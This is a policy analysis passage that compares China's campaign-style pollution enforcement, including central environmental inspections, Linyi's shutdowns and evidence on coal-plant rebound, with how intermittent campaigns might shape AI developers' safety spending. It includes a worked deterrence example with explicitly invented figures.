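The resource half of the model has become harder to defend as a general account. In van der Kamp's book, the Chinese state looks wealthy and well informed. Its revenue exceeds 20 percent of GDP, its environmental staff grew steadily for years, and automatic monitors report emissions in real time from all major industrial sources. Yet the shutdowns continued. She concludes that the center was short of control over its own officials, which suggests that the power half of the model matters more. (Money and staff could still be the main obstacle in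 a poor county, or in a new field where few people know how to test anything.)

In *Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement*, Dong, Ran and colleagues (2024) argue that a campaign's effect can last beyond the short term when the central government holds both formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, and real authority, which is effective control over it. Different levels of government often hold the two. A ministry may have the right to decide how strictly a city polices its factories, but if only the city knows what the factories are doing, the city has real authority over that decision.

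They tested this on data from 2014 to 2016 on "environmental administrative talks", in which the environment ministry summons local leaders to account for their pollution problems. The statistical results supported the argument. The effect was larger where local officials were older, better educated or had been in office longer. Tenure might help because an official who expects to stay has to live with the ministry's displeasure, but a well-established official could also be better at hiding problems.

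In February 2015, for example, the ministry summoned the mayor of Linyi after inspectors found major violations at 13 of the city's 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 large factories to stop production, and it cut the power to one industrial park at midnight without notice. It then ordered 412 more factories to reduce output. According to van der Kamp, fine-particle pollution fell by 25 percent between January and May. A senior local official later estimated that the campaign had led to the loss of 60,000 jobs and to defaults on 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in loans. A looming debt crisis forced the city to lift the production ban after several months. The central government clearly had authority over Linyi that spring, but the city may not have been able to keep complying in the same way.

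Repetition is a gentler route to lasting compliance. Shen and colleagues argue that recurring waves of inspections show local officials that the central government's priorities have not changed, and that officials adjust because they expect the inspectors to return. An official who goes easy on an important factory between waves therefore takes a risk that would not exist after a one-off crackdown. Shen and colleagues report that the compliance gap between economically influential firms and others narrowed significantly, even between waves, once the central environmental inspections became an institution.

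Zhou warns that campaigns lose their power to mobilize once they become routine, and the warning applies here. A supporter of regularized campaigns could accept this, because lost enthusiasm matters little if inspectors keep coming and keep finding problems.

Supporters also dispute the claim that local protection always returns. Since about 2013, the party's central disciplinary body has investigated city and county officials directly instead of leaving them to their immediate superiors. Environmental officials became more reluctant to shield firms, and several of the business people van der Kamp spoke to found that their connections no longer protected them. The older accounts of campaigns describe a period when those connections were stronger.

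The same study, which counts inspections, fines, punishments and closures in Chinese cities, gives little support to the idea that campaigns take resources away from routine enforcement. Between 2015 and 2017, cities with more campaign-style enforcement also had more routine enforcement. These appear to be raw totals, so a large industrial city would tend to score high on both, and the correlation can't show that campaigns leave routine work unharmed. Still, if campaigns simply took resources from routine enforcement, we would expect cities with more of one to have less of the other. Xiang (2024), in *The Campaign-Style Governance*, takes a more flexible position than Zhou and argues that campaigns and routine administration can replace, complement or reinforce each other. Xiang wants legal limits on what campaigns may target and how officials run them, because each level of government tends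 to add to the demands it receives from above, which distorts the original goal.

According to the summary of Feng's review, fear of the next campaign gives polluters a reason to volunteer for stricter rules if certified compliance earns them an exemption, as it did under Hebei's positive list. The threat of a campaign then partly substitutes for routine enforcement.

On this second view, AI campaigns would have lasting effects if developers expected AI to be on the CAC's list every year, with similar standards and experienced staff. They would then find it easier to keep a permanent compliance team than to assemble one each spring. The central CAC starts with some advantages because it already issues the filing numbers and can check public chatbots remotely.

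But under Dong and colleagues' distinction, centralization alone would give Beijing formal but not real authority over dangerous AI capabilities. Centralization takes authority away from local governments, which were often the ones hiding the facts about pollution. With a frontier model, the developer has most of the relevant knowledge. An emissions monitor can measure what comes out of a chimney, but no comparable instrument can detect whether a model would help someone attack a power grid. Even with complete control over its provincial offices, the CAC would need its own skilled testers, or access to the developer's records and staff, to find out.

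### How firms learn to manage political risk

The first two views treat a campaign as pressure to comply and focus on how long that pressure lasts. The third focuses on what a firm learns from being hit by a campaign. If good compliance did not protect the firm last time, it may sensibly spend its money on something else.

#### What business people call arbitrary

van der Kamp's interviews, which took place between 2015 and 2021, started from a puzzle. Chinese polluters have lived with sudden crackdowns for decades and might have been expected to get used to them, yet in recent years they had begun to complain loudly that enforcement was arbitrary. She takes her definition from Max Weber. State action is arbitrary if it breaks stable expectations about how officials carry out their duties, whether or not it breaks the law.

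The business people objected mainly to the same firms repeatedly facing campaigns and routine inspections at once over the same pollution, which van der Kamp calls "two-track enforcement". They objected little to campaigns alone, and the more compliant ones even welcomed stricter routine inspections. Under routine enforcement, officials implicitly promise to leave a firm alone if it cleans up, but they break that promise during a campaign.

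One of her cases is a large, profitable factory in southern China. It had bought pollution-control equipment, partly under pressure from the city, and had stayed open through a campaign that closed many other plants. Then officials began ordering it to stop production, at first for ten days, later for a week in every month, and eventually for two days out of three. It lost orders and, with less income, struggled to pay to run the equipment. The owner was thinking of moving to Southeast Asia, where he thought enforcement was more stable.

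The chemical industry in Jiangsu province had similar trouble. Every few months officials halted production across whole areas to reduce smog or clear the sky for a political event, and compliant plants had to stop too. In 2019 a group of large companies at the European Chamber of Commerce protested that years of meeting higher standards had earned them nothing. They also pointed out that stopping a furnace suddenly can release a lot of carbon monoxide that must be burned off, so obeying the campaign increased emissions.

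Firms could no longer safely rely on political connections. After a deadly chemical plant explosion in 2019, provincial officials moved factories into industrial parks and warned that one major violation would close the entire park. The managers of one park tried to attract new companies by boasting that they had shut down 35 factories for pollution violations. They reasoned that only strictness toward neighboring factories could still protect a company.

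Van der Kamp suspected that polluters complain about any enforcement that works, so she checked their complaints against reports in the yearbooks of 283 cities for 2009 to 2017, leaving out the central inspections. Local campaign-style enforcement rose after 2015 and jumped between 2016 and 2017. In all but two of the years, at least a fifth of the cities recorded both styles of enforcement.

This confirms that the pattern was widespread, although a fifth of cities is well short of a majority. A city counts as two-track if it used both styles at any point in a year, and the figures don't show whether both were applied to the same firms. More seriously, the study documents enforcement and complaints but not how firms responded. Van der Kamp leaves the question of whether uncertainty makes polluters comply less to further research.

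#### Why officials punish compliant firms

In *Clean Air at What Cost?*, van der Kamp argues that cities close even clean factories because the central government can verify closures more easily than routine enforcement. Inspectors from Beijing would find it hard to check that a city is policing hundreds of different factories correctly, but they can easily see whether all of them have stopped. Air quality then improves fast enough that one more check will show whether the city obeyed. She calls this approach "blunt force" regulation. Between 2010 and 2015 it affected factories in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities, and she finds that it reduced pollution by more than conventional measures did.

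The drawback is that compliance loses its value. In one southern county, officials who had crushed a waste-recycling industry urged the surviving factories to move into a cleaner industrial park. One owner refused, asking "will that really make me clean enough?" His doubt was reasonable, because the park then had only the most basic infrastructure.

In AI, blunt force might mean ordering every chatbot in the country to switch off video generation for a month after a scandal over fake videos. The authorities could confirm compliance in minutes. The company with the best safeguards would lose as much business as the company with none, and its safety team would then have some difficulty justifying spending on safeguards.

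#### Zhang's cycle of leniency and crackdown

In *Agility Over Stability*, the legal scholar Zhang (2022) gives a broader account of why firms in China face such swings, centered on how information reaches national leaders. These leaders have great power but limited expertise and time, so they delegate to specialized regulators. While the leaders are promoting a sector's growth, the regulators avoid strict action that might hinder it. Companies lobby to keep enforcement light and look for gaps between agencies, and the public has few ways to complain. Problems therefore build up until there is a crisis. The leaders then mobilize everyone, and the regulators, who have little to fear from the courts, tend to go too far.

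Her main example is the crackdown on technology companies that began in late 2020. The payments company Ant had presented itself as a technology firm, which helped it avoid the rules for financial institutions. After its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized China's financial regulation, the government stopped Ant's stock market listing 48 hours before trading was due to start. Regulators later fined Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan a total of $3.3 billion, and opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York.

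Zhang calls the companies "pliant", meaning that they obey orders while still trying to shape their surroundings. Alibaba, for example, thanked the regulators for a fine of almost $2.8 billion. Firms rarely go to court, and they protect themselves by aligning their business plans with the leadership's current agenda. An excerpt from Zhang's later book, *High Wire*, adds that technology bosses put vast sums into charities and socially beneficial projects to head off further political pressure. Such donations may do some good, but they don't fix the conduct the regulator objected to.

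How much of this counts as political risk depends on why the crackdown happened. Zhang describes two camps and thinks both have a point. Critics such as Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette think the crackdown gave officials a chance to prove their loyalty before a party congress. Supporters see it as an overdue attempt to restrain monopolies and protect workers and merchants. Behaving better would have done little to keep a company out of trouble if the critics are right, but quite a lot if the supporters are.

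Her assessment has become more negative. In 2022 she thought the crackdown had restored some balance between innovation and regulation, but that it was too early to tell whether the change would last. By 2024, in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, she saw few if any positive outcomes. The campaign had scared off investors and seemed to have strengthened the dominant firms it was supposed to restrain.

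#### The cycle applied to AI

The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarizes Zhang's regulatory pattern as a relaxed period, a sudden tightening and another relaxed period. Zhang thinks AI has been in a relaxed period. Zhang (2024) argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the 2023 measures and various local AI laws do little to protect the Chinese public, and that much of their function is to inform and coordinate the industry. In a 2024 Project Syndicate interview published in The Strategist, she said that today's leniency "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow".

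If bad news travels slowly up the hierarchy, leaders may learn about a serious AI harm too late to reverse it, a concern Angela Huyue Zhang raises in a new paper. Unlike a monopoly, which a government can break up even ten years late, a dangerous model can't be taken back once its weights are on thousands of computers.

Beijing has added rules since 2024, including the ones on labels and AI companions, and has run AI campaigns. But the notes to Sinica's *The Platform State* (2026), a podcast with Zhang and the management scholar Alex Yang, still describe the regulation of generative AI as light-touch. On that reading, the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 were not yet the harsh phase of the cycle. The same notes mention that a national AI fund has taken a small voting stake in DeepSeek, which favors the use of Chinese chips. A developer seeking political protection might therefore benefit more from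 running its models on domestic chips than from hiring people to test them for dangerous capabilities.

The third view predicts that AI developers will keep whatever earns them protection, including good relations with the CAC, tidy records and prompt obedience on content. They would be wary of expensive safety work that regulators cannot see. They might also avoid writing down alarming test results, because a record of a known danger could be used against them in a crackdown.

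#### Where this view is vulnerable

Firms sometimes benefit from complying. The app-privacy campaigns tested apps one at a time, and those that passed could stay in the stores. AI filing also works model by model. If AI campaigns follow that pattern, a careful developer has much less reason for cynicism than the factory owner in southern China. Researchers could test this by checking whether companies that had filed their models and followed the rules were punished anyway.

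The Jiangsu case also supports two readings. Connected companies there found that their connections no longer protected them, and they had to either improve their standards dramatically or join a heavily monitored park. A supporter of the second view could fairly call this successful enforcement. Van der Kamp would answer that compliance didn't guarantee protection either, because a neighbor's violation could still close the park, and that some owners faced with two bad options stop investing or leave.

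Leaving is harder for an AI company. The host of the Sinica podcast mentions that leading Chinese AI researchers face exit bans and that the sale of the AI company Manus to Meta had to be unwound. Developers who can't leave may put up with more unpredictability than factory owners would, but that doesn't mean they will spend more on safety.

Shen and colleagues found that repeated campaigns helped, while the business people interviewed found them maddening. Both may be right, because a campaign that the ministry runs regularly can still surprise a factory. Shen and colleagues studied central inspections, which came in structured waves and were aimed largely at local officials' incentives. Many of the business people were complaining about local shutdowns that they couldn't predict.

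### Where the views part

All three views allow that a campaign can change what firms do while it is running, and none treats ordinary local enforcement as adequate. They differ on four questions.

| | Effects fade | Campaigns can build compliance | Firms manage political risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the gains last? | Only while officials are paying attention | Yes, if the center keeps control or the campaigns recur predictably | Outward obedience lasts, but firms may invest less in real compliance |
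| Does the hazard itself fall? | Briefly, with a rebound | Yes, if the rules target the hazard | Sometimes sharply, at high cost, where officials can see the result |
| Do firms keep what they build? | They let costly work lapse | They keep permanent teams and systems | They keep what earns them protection |
| Do campaigns reach severe AI risks? | Perhaps after a scandal, and not for long | Yes, once the center has standards and can check them | Late, after an incident, and possibly in a blunt way |

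The easiest question to study is whether gains last, because researchers can compare a firm's behavior during and after a campaign. Some measurements of pollution after inspectors leave show lasting gains and others do not, which is one reason the disagreement persists.

Showing that a campaign reduced the hazard itself requires different evidence. Shen and colleagues' result concerns the gap between influential firms and others, which can narrow without the air getting much cleaner. Measured results and the actual hazard could differ more in AI. A chatbot that refuses all 500 of the regulator's forbidden questions might still help a patient attacker who asks in a way that the regulator didn't think of.

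Researchers would have to study firms from the inside to find out whether they keep what they build. A company might keep its compliance department for ten years but gradually fill it with people whose job is to deal with officials. From outside, this would seem to support the second view, though it is closer to what the third view predicts.

The question about severe AI risks is the hardest, because earlier campaigns mostly dealt with harms that had already happened. Van Rooij's handbook chapter, *The Campaign Enforcement Style*, describes campaigns as pursuing salient targets, sometimes after a scandal. Smog and unpaid wages are salient because people suffer from them every day. A model that could help someone make a weapon may cause no visible harm until somebody uses it, so officials would need another reason to target it.

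## How a developer weighs safety spending when enforcement is intermittent

A company deciding whether to keep a safeguard running between campaigns can compare the safeguard's cost with the losses it expects without it. Economists have analyzed lawbreaking this way since the 1960s, and some have extended the analysis to crackdowns, when the risk of punishment rises temporarily. The analysis shows which facts matter in choosing among the three views of campaigns, but it can't settle which view is right.

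### Deterrence when the risk of punishment changes

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. A company that ignores a rule faces an expected sanction equal to the chance that inspectors catch it multiplied by the resulting loss. A 1 percent chance of losing 50 million yuan is an expected sanction of 500,000 yuan. Doubling either the chance or the penalty doubles the expected sanction, although Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally think the chance of conviction matters more.

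The criminologist Lawrence Sherman distinguished two effects of a police crackdown. Initial deterrence is the fall in offending during the crackdown, and residual deterrence is the part of that fall that continues after the crackdown ends. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2015) reports that Sherman's 1990 review found residual deterrence mainly in anecdotal evidence, much of it about drink driving. Sherman advised police to publicize the start of a crackdown and keep its end secret, so that people would go on overestimating the risk. He also warned that the tactic would stop working if police overused it. Chinese ministries, by contrast, often print the closing date in the opening notice.

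Residual deterrence can occur even when companies have accurate expectations about the regulator. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, a regulator finds it costly to move its staff from one problem to another. When it punishes a company, other companies learn that it is active in their market and reasonably expect it to stay for a while, so they comply. Offending resumes later, as the regulator becomes more likely to have moved on. The effect lasts longer when moving staff is more expensive, which suggests that a permanent testing platform could prolong a campaign's effect even after political attention has gone. In the model, a permanently higher fine can also increase offending in the long run, because the regulator responds by inspecting less often, although Dilmé and Garrett caution that this result depends on the model's details.

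Concentrating inspections can also make sense when everybody knows their odds of being inspected. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) give the example of 100 citizens, half of whom would commit a crime unless they were certain of getting caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, nobody is certain of a check and 50 people offend. If half the citizens have brown eyes and the police announce that they will check only those people, the brown-eyed citizens all behave and only about 25 people offend. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd applied the theory to announced speed checks in a Belgian province, using records of 6.5 million cars. They estimated that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement was close to its cost.

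Targeting a group works only if its members can't leave it, as with a group defined by eye color. A company can often leave the targeted group by moving an activity from a campaign month to a quiet one, as some factories in northern China did.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asked when inspectors should announce what they will check. If a few police officers hide along a long road, the risk of being caught at any one point may be too small to slow anyone down. The police would then do better to announce where they are, so that drivers at least slow down there. Secrecy is better when even a small risk is enough to change behavior. Lazear applied the same reasoning to exams and concluded that students who find learning difficult should know exactly what the test requires. China's filing standard for chatbots lists 31 risks, which makes it close to an announced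 test. It probably gets a weak developer to do some work it would otherwise skip, but it gives a strong developer little reason to look for risks that are not on the list.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A safeguard costs a developer 2 million yuan a month, and the developer loses 50 million yuan if inspectors find it missing. Each year has a four-month campaign, when inspectors have a 30 percent chance a month of noticing a missing safeguard, and eight quiet months, when they have a 1 percent chance a month.

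| Situation | Monthly chance that inspectors notice | Expected monthly loss without the safeguard | Cheaper choice at 2 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign month | 30% | 15 million | Run it |
| Quiet month, date of next campaign known | 1% | 0.5 million | Drop it, unless restarting costs more than 12 million |
| Quiet month, with a 12.5% chance of an unannounced campaign | About 4.6% | About 2.3 million | Keep running it |
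| Campaign month, but the missing safeguard is a dangerous-capability evaluation | 2% | 1 million | Never run it |

The developer complies during the campaign because the safeguard costs 2 million a month, much less than the 15 million it would expect to lose by dropping it. Once the campaign ends, dropping the safeguard saves 2 million a month and adds an expected loss of only half a million. The developer gains 1.5 million a month, or 12 million over the eight quiet months, so it will let the safeguard lapse unless restarting it would cost more than that.

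A government that could spread this inspection effort evenly would do better without the campaign. The monthly chance of detection would be about 10.7 percent all year, the expected loss would be 5.3 million, and the developer would never lapse. Concentrating inspections helps only when inspectors are scarcer. If they could achieve only a 9 percent monthly chance of detection during the campaign, spreading their effort evenly would bring the expected loss to about 1.8 million and the developer would never comply, while the campaign would secure four months of compliance. But Beijing may not be able to spread its effort evenly, because the pressure from senior leaders that makes campaign inspections work is temporary.

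### The cost of starting again

Karplus and Wu (2019) studied Chinese coal power plants during month-long visits by central inspectors. Sulfur dioxide fell by 25 to 27 percent, then returned to its old level about two months after the inspectors left. The plants had mostly responded in ways that were easy to reverse, by switching on scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the exhaust, or by temporarily producing less electricity. A scrubber is expensive to install, but a plant that already owns one can turn it off and then on again when the inspectors return, so its restart cost is close to zero.

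The cost of restarting AI safety work depends mainly on where the engineers have gone. If they have only moved to another team, the company can call them back cheaply, and the example implies that it will let safety work lapse. If they have left for a competitor, restarting might take months of hiring, so a company that foresees this has a reason to keep them working on safety.

A high start-up cost can also keep a developer from complying at all. In the example, running the safeguard during one campaign saves the developer 52 million yuan in expected sanctions, net of the monthly cost. A developer that expected no further campaigns would not spend more than that to set it up. A regulator could avoid this problem by making safeguards costly to drop while keeping the start-up cost low, for instance by requiring a company that drops a safeguard to file its model again.

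### Predictability and the length of the warning

With a 12.5 percent monthly chance of an unannounced campaign, the average wait is still eight months, as in the fixed schedule. But the developer no longer knows which months are safe, and that alone raises the expected monthly loss from 0.5 million to about 2.3 million yuan. This is enough to keep the safeguard in place only by a thin margin, since the developer would go back to dropping it if the chance fell below about 10.3 percent.

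A research brief from the Cato Institute (2022) similarly concludes from the literature on audits that random audits work better than predictable ones when monitoring is costly and people can hide what they do. The brief also warns against judging enforcement by its immediate results, before its targets have had time to find loopholes. The intervals between the central inspections that Shen and colleagues studied had no fixed length, which may help explain why the inspections influenced powerful firms even between visits.

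China also has a standing "double-random" program, which since 2016 has required local governments to send randomly chosen inspectors to randomly chosen polluters, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Choosing the inspector at random makes it harder for a factory to cultivate the official who will visit. The State Council's 2024 directive instead makes campaigns more predictable, because a published inspection plan helps a developer work out when it can relax its safety efforts with little risk of inspection.

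Surprise matters little if the developer can fix the problem before being punished. The example assumes that an unannounced campaign exposes the developer for a full month. If the developer could restore the safeguard in a week, its expected monthly loss would fall to about 0.9 million yuan and it would let the safeguard lapse. Given the five working days that Jing and colleagues reported for app-privacy violations, a developer could probably restore missing labels on images, but it might struggle to carefully evaluate whether its model can help with cyberattacks. A short deadline therefore puts more pressure on developers to maintain safeguards that take longer to restore, provided that inspectors check the quality of the repairs.

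The best timing for inspections depends on the task and on how accurate the inspections are. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an employer who inspects a worker on a long project. If the worker's main task is to prevent a breakdown, random inspections motivate the worker at the lowest cost. A worker who neglects the job expects the project to fail soon anyway, so an inspection that might come tomorrow has more influence than one fixed for a distant date. Preventing an AI disaster looks like this kind of task. But the result assumes that inspections are fairly accurate. When neglect often leaves no trace, a second inspection soon after the first will probably find nothing new, and if inspections are imprecise enough, it is best to hold them at regular, widely spaced times. Tests for dangerous capabilities may well be that imprecise, and if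 so, a fixed schedule would work better than surprise visits.

### What inspectors can detect

If compliance costs 2 million yuan a month and the sanction is 50 million, complying saves money only when the monthly chance of detection is above 4 percent. If inspectors had only a 2 percent chance of detecting a skipped dangerous-capability evaluation in each month of a campaign, the expected sanction would be 1 million yuan a month, half the cost of complying. Longer or more frequent campaigns wouldn't change that monthly comparison. With a sanction of 10 million, the current ceiling for prohibited content under the Cybersecurity Law, the chance of detection would have to be above 20 percent. The example also assumes that a developer would be sanctioned for skipping the evaluation, although no binding Chinese rule clearly requires such an evaluation.

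Pollution inspectors have become better at finding violations without campaigns. In 2025 China's environment ministry cut on-site checks by nearly 40 percent while the share that found a problem rose, a change that officials attributed to satellites, AI and data analysis, according to Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026). Because there were far fewer checks, the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that each polluter is more likely to get caught. The head of Chengdu's environmental bureau described the older situation in *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control* as a cat-and-mouse game in which "Jerrys don't behave when Tom's not around". If a satellite can watch a factory all year, campaign months and quiet months differ less.

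The simplest way to detect more violations by AI developers would be to require each one to submit an evaluation report. Inspectors would almost always notice a missing report, but they would still find it hard to tell a serious evaluation from a weak one, so the cheapest way to comply would be to submit a report based on easy tests.

### Release delays, rivals and closure

The monthly bill may be the smallest part of an evaluation's cost. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that waiting for results delays a release by two weeks and loses the developer 10 million yuan of business. The evaluation then costs 12 million yuan that month, and it would be worthwhile only if inspectors had at least a 24 percent chance of noticing that the developer had skipped it.

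A developer loses less business from a delay if a campaign makes every Chinese developer wait, because domestic customers then have fewer alternatives. This is an advantage of campaigns over punishing one company at a time, though campaigns don't stop foreign rivals.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled three labs racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. The model assumes, based on a published scenario, that the race takes 18 months. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, it takes 69 months. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less. Safety audits don't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speed. Requiring every lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54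 percent, while the common rule lowers it to 4 percent. These figures depend heavily on the assumed scenario, but the mechanism is plausible for China too, where an inspection could confirm that a developer runs its tests without changing how fast it builds the next model.

Openness could weaken the race between labs. In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Chinese developers publish many of their models, but usually after keeping the research private for a while, so they fall well short of the immediate publication the model assumes.

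*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental evidence about how rivals affect these choices. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but added to the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, but it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, neither of which the researchers had planned in advance. Players in an online game are also a poor proxy for a company with legal advice. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a larger fine would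 deter unsafe development as reliably as the arithmetic implies.

Losing the right to operate could outweigh all of this. If closure would cost the developer 2 billion yuan, a 1 percent chance of detection would be worth 20 million a month, and the developer would keep the safeguard running all year. It would even pay for the evaluation, though inspectors would notice a skipped one only 2 percent of the time. But the developer has to believe that officials would really close it. If it thinks they would close a leading AI company in only one such case in a hundred, the expected loss from skipping the evaluation falls to 0.4 million yuan a month, and skipping it is cheaper again. Officials might make the threat more believable by increasing penalties in steps. *How Transplanted Institutions Diverge*, a study of a Chinese pilot of per-day pollution fines, describes a two-stage penalty that lets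 a regulator reserve its harshest treatment for previous violators.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes that inspectors never punish a developer that runs the safeguard. Many of the factory owners in van der Kamp's interviews would disagree. If inspectors also penalized compliant developers in 26 percent of campaign months, running the safeguard would reduce the risk of punishment by only 4 percentage points, just enough to cover its cost. If they penalized compliant developers more often than that, the safeguard would cost more than it saved, even at the height of a campaign.

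Companies also don't know these probabilities and have to guess them from what happened to others. A cautious developer may keep a safeguard even when dropping it has the lower expected cost, because the company couldn't survive a single 50 million yuan loss. A company can also cut safety work partially by keeping a team but giving it less time, which inspectors may not notice.

Customers can give a developer reasons to spend on safety even without inspections. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a company that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. Those businesses bear the cost when the model gives bad advice or insults a customer, so they will pay more for a safer one. The developer may still invest too little, because it shares the benefit with its buyers. Mandatory minimum standards raise safety in this model, though strict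 ones may drive the developer out of the market. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. Customers have less reason to pay to prevent catastrophes, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

Finally, the people who run a company may care about safety for its own sake. They may want to know whether their model could help someone attack a hospital, regardless of what the regulator can see. If they valued that knowledge at more than 2 million yuan a month, they would pay for the evaluation even without inspectors. If they valued it at 1.2 million, they would pay only during a campaign, when the 2 percent chance of detection would be enough to persuade them.

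## Does compliance last after inspectors leave? Evidence from pollution control

Pollution control offers the best evidence on whether a campaign's gains last, because automatic monitors keep recording after the inspectors leave. Most of the research covers the central environmental inspections, whose first round reached every province in mainland China between early 2016 and September 2017. Researchers disagree about how long that round's effects lasted. Sulfur dioxide around coal power plants was rising again within months, but other studies found improvements in city air, water and company investment that seemed to last for years.

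### How the central inspections worked

The inspections grew out of Beijing's smog of January 2013, when fine-particle pollution peaked at nearly 22 times the World Health Organization's guideline, according to Shen and colleagues. In July 2015 a central reform commission approved the creation of inspection teams. Each team spent about a month in a province, checking environmental bureaus and factories in its cities. The teams were hard for mayors to ignore because they were headed by serving or recently retired leaders of provincial or ministerial rank.

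*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) describes the stages of an inspection. Central officials chose the next provinces to inspect several weeks in advance and tried to keep them secret, though some local governments may have known up to six weeks ahead. The inspection team, drawn mainly from the environment ministry and the party's General Office, then made unannounced visits to firms and opened hotlines, mailboxes and social media channels for complaints. The city's environmental bureau had to verify each complaint while the team watched. A firm with a confirmed violation could face a fine, an order to fix the problem or a shutdown. After the team left, it sent the province a report, and the local government had 30 days to submit a plan answering every finding. The province then had to publish the plan and report on its progress.

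By the end of the first round, the teams had received about 135,000 complaints, and the authorities had punished about 29,000 companies and fined them 1.43 billion yuan in total. That is roughly 49,000 yuan (about $7,700) per company, a very small sum for a power plant. The consequences for individuals were more serious. The authorities detained 1,527 people and held 18,199 officials accountable, 875 of them senior enough to lead a county or a department.

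The chili sauce maker Laoganma paid a lot of tax in the city of Guiyang, where residents had complained for years about greasy fumes from its plants. To attract the company, a local government had taken over responsibility for its pollution control, paid for it with public money and signed a contract limiting what the environmental bureau could enforce. When inspectors arrived in April 2017, they received 19 complaints about Laoganma in three days. They met with the company four times that year, and the city and the province followed with meetings and a deadline. According to reports cited by Shen and colleagues, Laoganma eventually fixed the problem by using new technology and moving a factory, which it is unlikely to move back after the inspectors leave.

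Companies did not know at first whether the inspectors would return. The government announced repeat inspections only after the first round had ended, in December 2017. Teams returned in 2018 for a "look-back" to check whether places had fixed the violations found earlier, and a full second round ran from 2019 to 2022. Plant managers inspected in 2016 therefore had less reason to prepare for another visit than managers did in 2018.

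### Power plants during and after a visit

Karplus and Wu studied 973 coal power plants in 89 cities across six provinces. For each plant, they took hourly sulfur dioxide readings from May 2014 to May 2018 at the nearest public air monitor and averaged them by week. They compared plants in cities under inspection with plants in cities not included in that round, weighting the comparison group to resemble the inspected plants in characteristics including age, ownership, local income and earlier pollution. Every province was due to be inspected, and the order had little to do with how polluted each one was, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

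Sulfur dioxide fell by about 22 to 24 percent during the visits. The 25 to 27 percent figure is in log points, which slightly exaggerate a fall. The drop was about as large as the one that followed a recent tightening of national emission standards, but the drop during the visits disappeared within two to three months.

The exact figures depend on the analysis, but all of the estimates show a large improvement during the visit and a substantial loss afterwards. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, put the drop at 35 to 39 percent, again with a gradual return to earlier levels. Other estimates from the same line of research range from 25 to 52 percent for the drop and from 54 to 62 percent for the later reversion, so some of the gain may have survived.

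The timing also helps explain why the plants had been polluting. Karplus and Wu considered three possible reasons in the 2019 version of the paper. If managers had merely been unaware that pollution mattered, telling them so would not have been enough to make them clean up. If they had lacked training, pollution should have stayed low once they learned what to do. If they had lacked a strong enough incentive, pollution should have fallen under scrutiny and risen again afterwards, as it did.

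Money may explain why plants had little incentive to run their scrubbers. Karplus and Wu cite an estimate that running a scrubber costs about a quarter of a generator's profit margin. Plants with scrubbers could also sell their electricity at a higher price, but it is unclear whether anyone checked that the scrubbers were on. A plant could perhaps switch its scrubber off to save the running cost and still get the higher price.

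Pollution came back fastest at state-owned plants that answered to the central government. These plants had cleaned up about as much as the others during the inspections, but once the teams left, the city's environmental bureau had to deal alone with companies that outranked it. Plant size did not explain the difference. This result counts against a simple version of the argument that central control makes compliance last. Central officials had access to the automated air data and could presumably have seen the pollution returning.

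Public complaints did little to prolong the gains. Plants that received complaints cut their pollution more during the inspections but also returned to their old levels faster. Residents complained about nearby nuisances, from barbecue stalls to aluminum smelters, and were no more likely to report the power plants that had been polluting most. The government could learn from complaints what bothered residents, but they were a poor way to find the worst polluters.

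### Longer-lasting gains in city air and water

Jia and Chen reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Could campaign-style enforcement improve environmental performance?* (2019). Using daily air pollution data, they compared cities before and after inspection with cities that inspectors had not yet reached, and found that the improvement grew after the inspectors left and then persisted. *Has central environmental protection inspection improved air quality?* combines a similar comparison with an in-depth interview. It also reports sustained gains, which it attributes to inspections strengthening routine enforcement.

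A larger study, *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), is less encouraging. It used nearly 593,000 daily observations from 285 cities between January 2013 and April 2019 to test whether the air quality index, on which higher numbers mean dirtier air, changed suddenly when inspectors arrived. The index fell by about 2.7 points from an average of 79.5, or around 3 percent, a result that only just met a lenient standard of statistical significance. Over the next three years or so, the index tended to rise again. The researchers suspect that local governments slowly relaxed their supervision and that companies increased production to make up for their losses.

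Rain and wind dropped noticeably when the inspectors arrived, which complicates this result. Feng, Cheng and colleagues adjusted for weather, and calm, dry days usually make smog worse, so the weather probably did not cause the improvement. But an effect of 3 percent is small enough that the choice of adjustment could matter.

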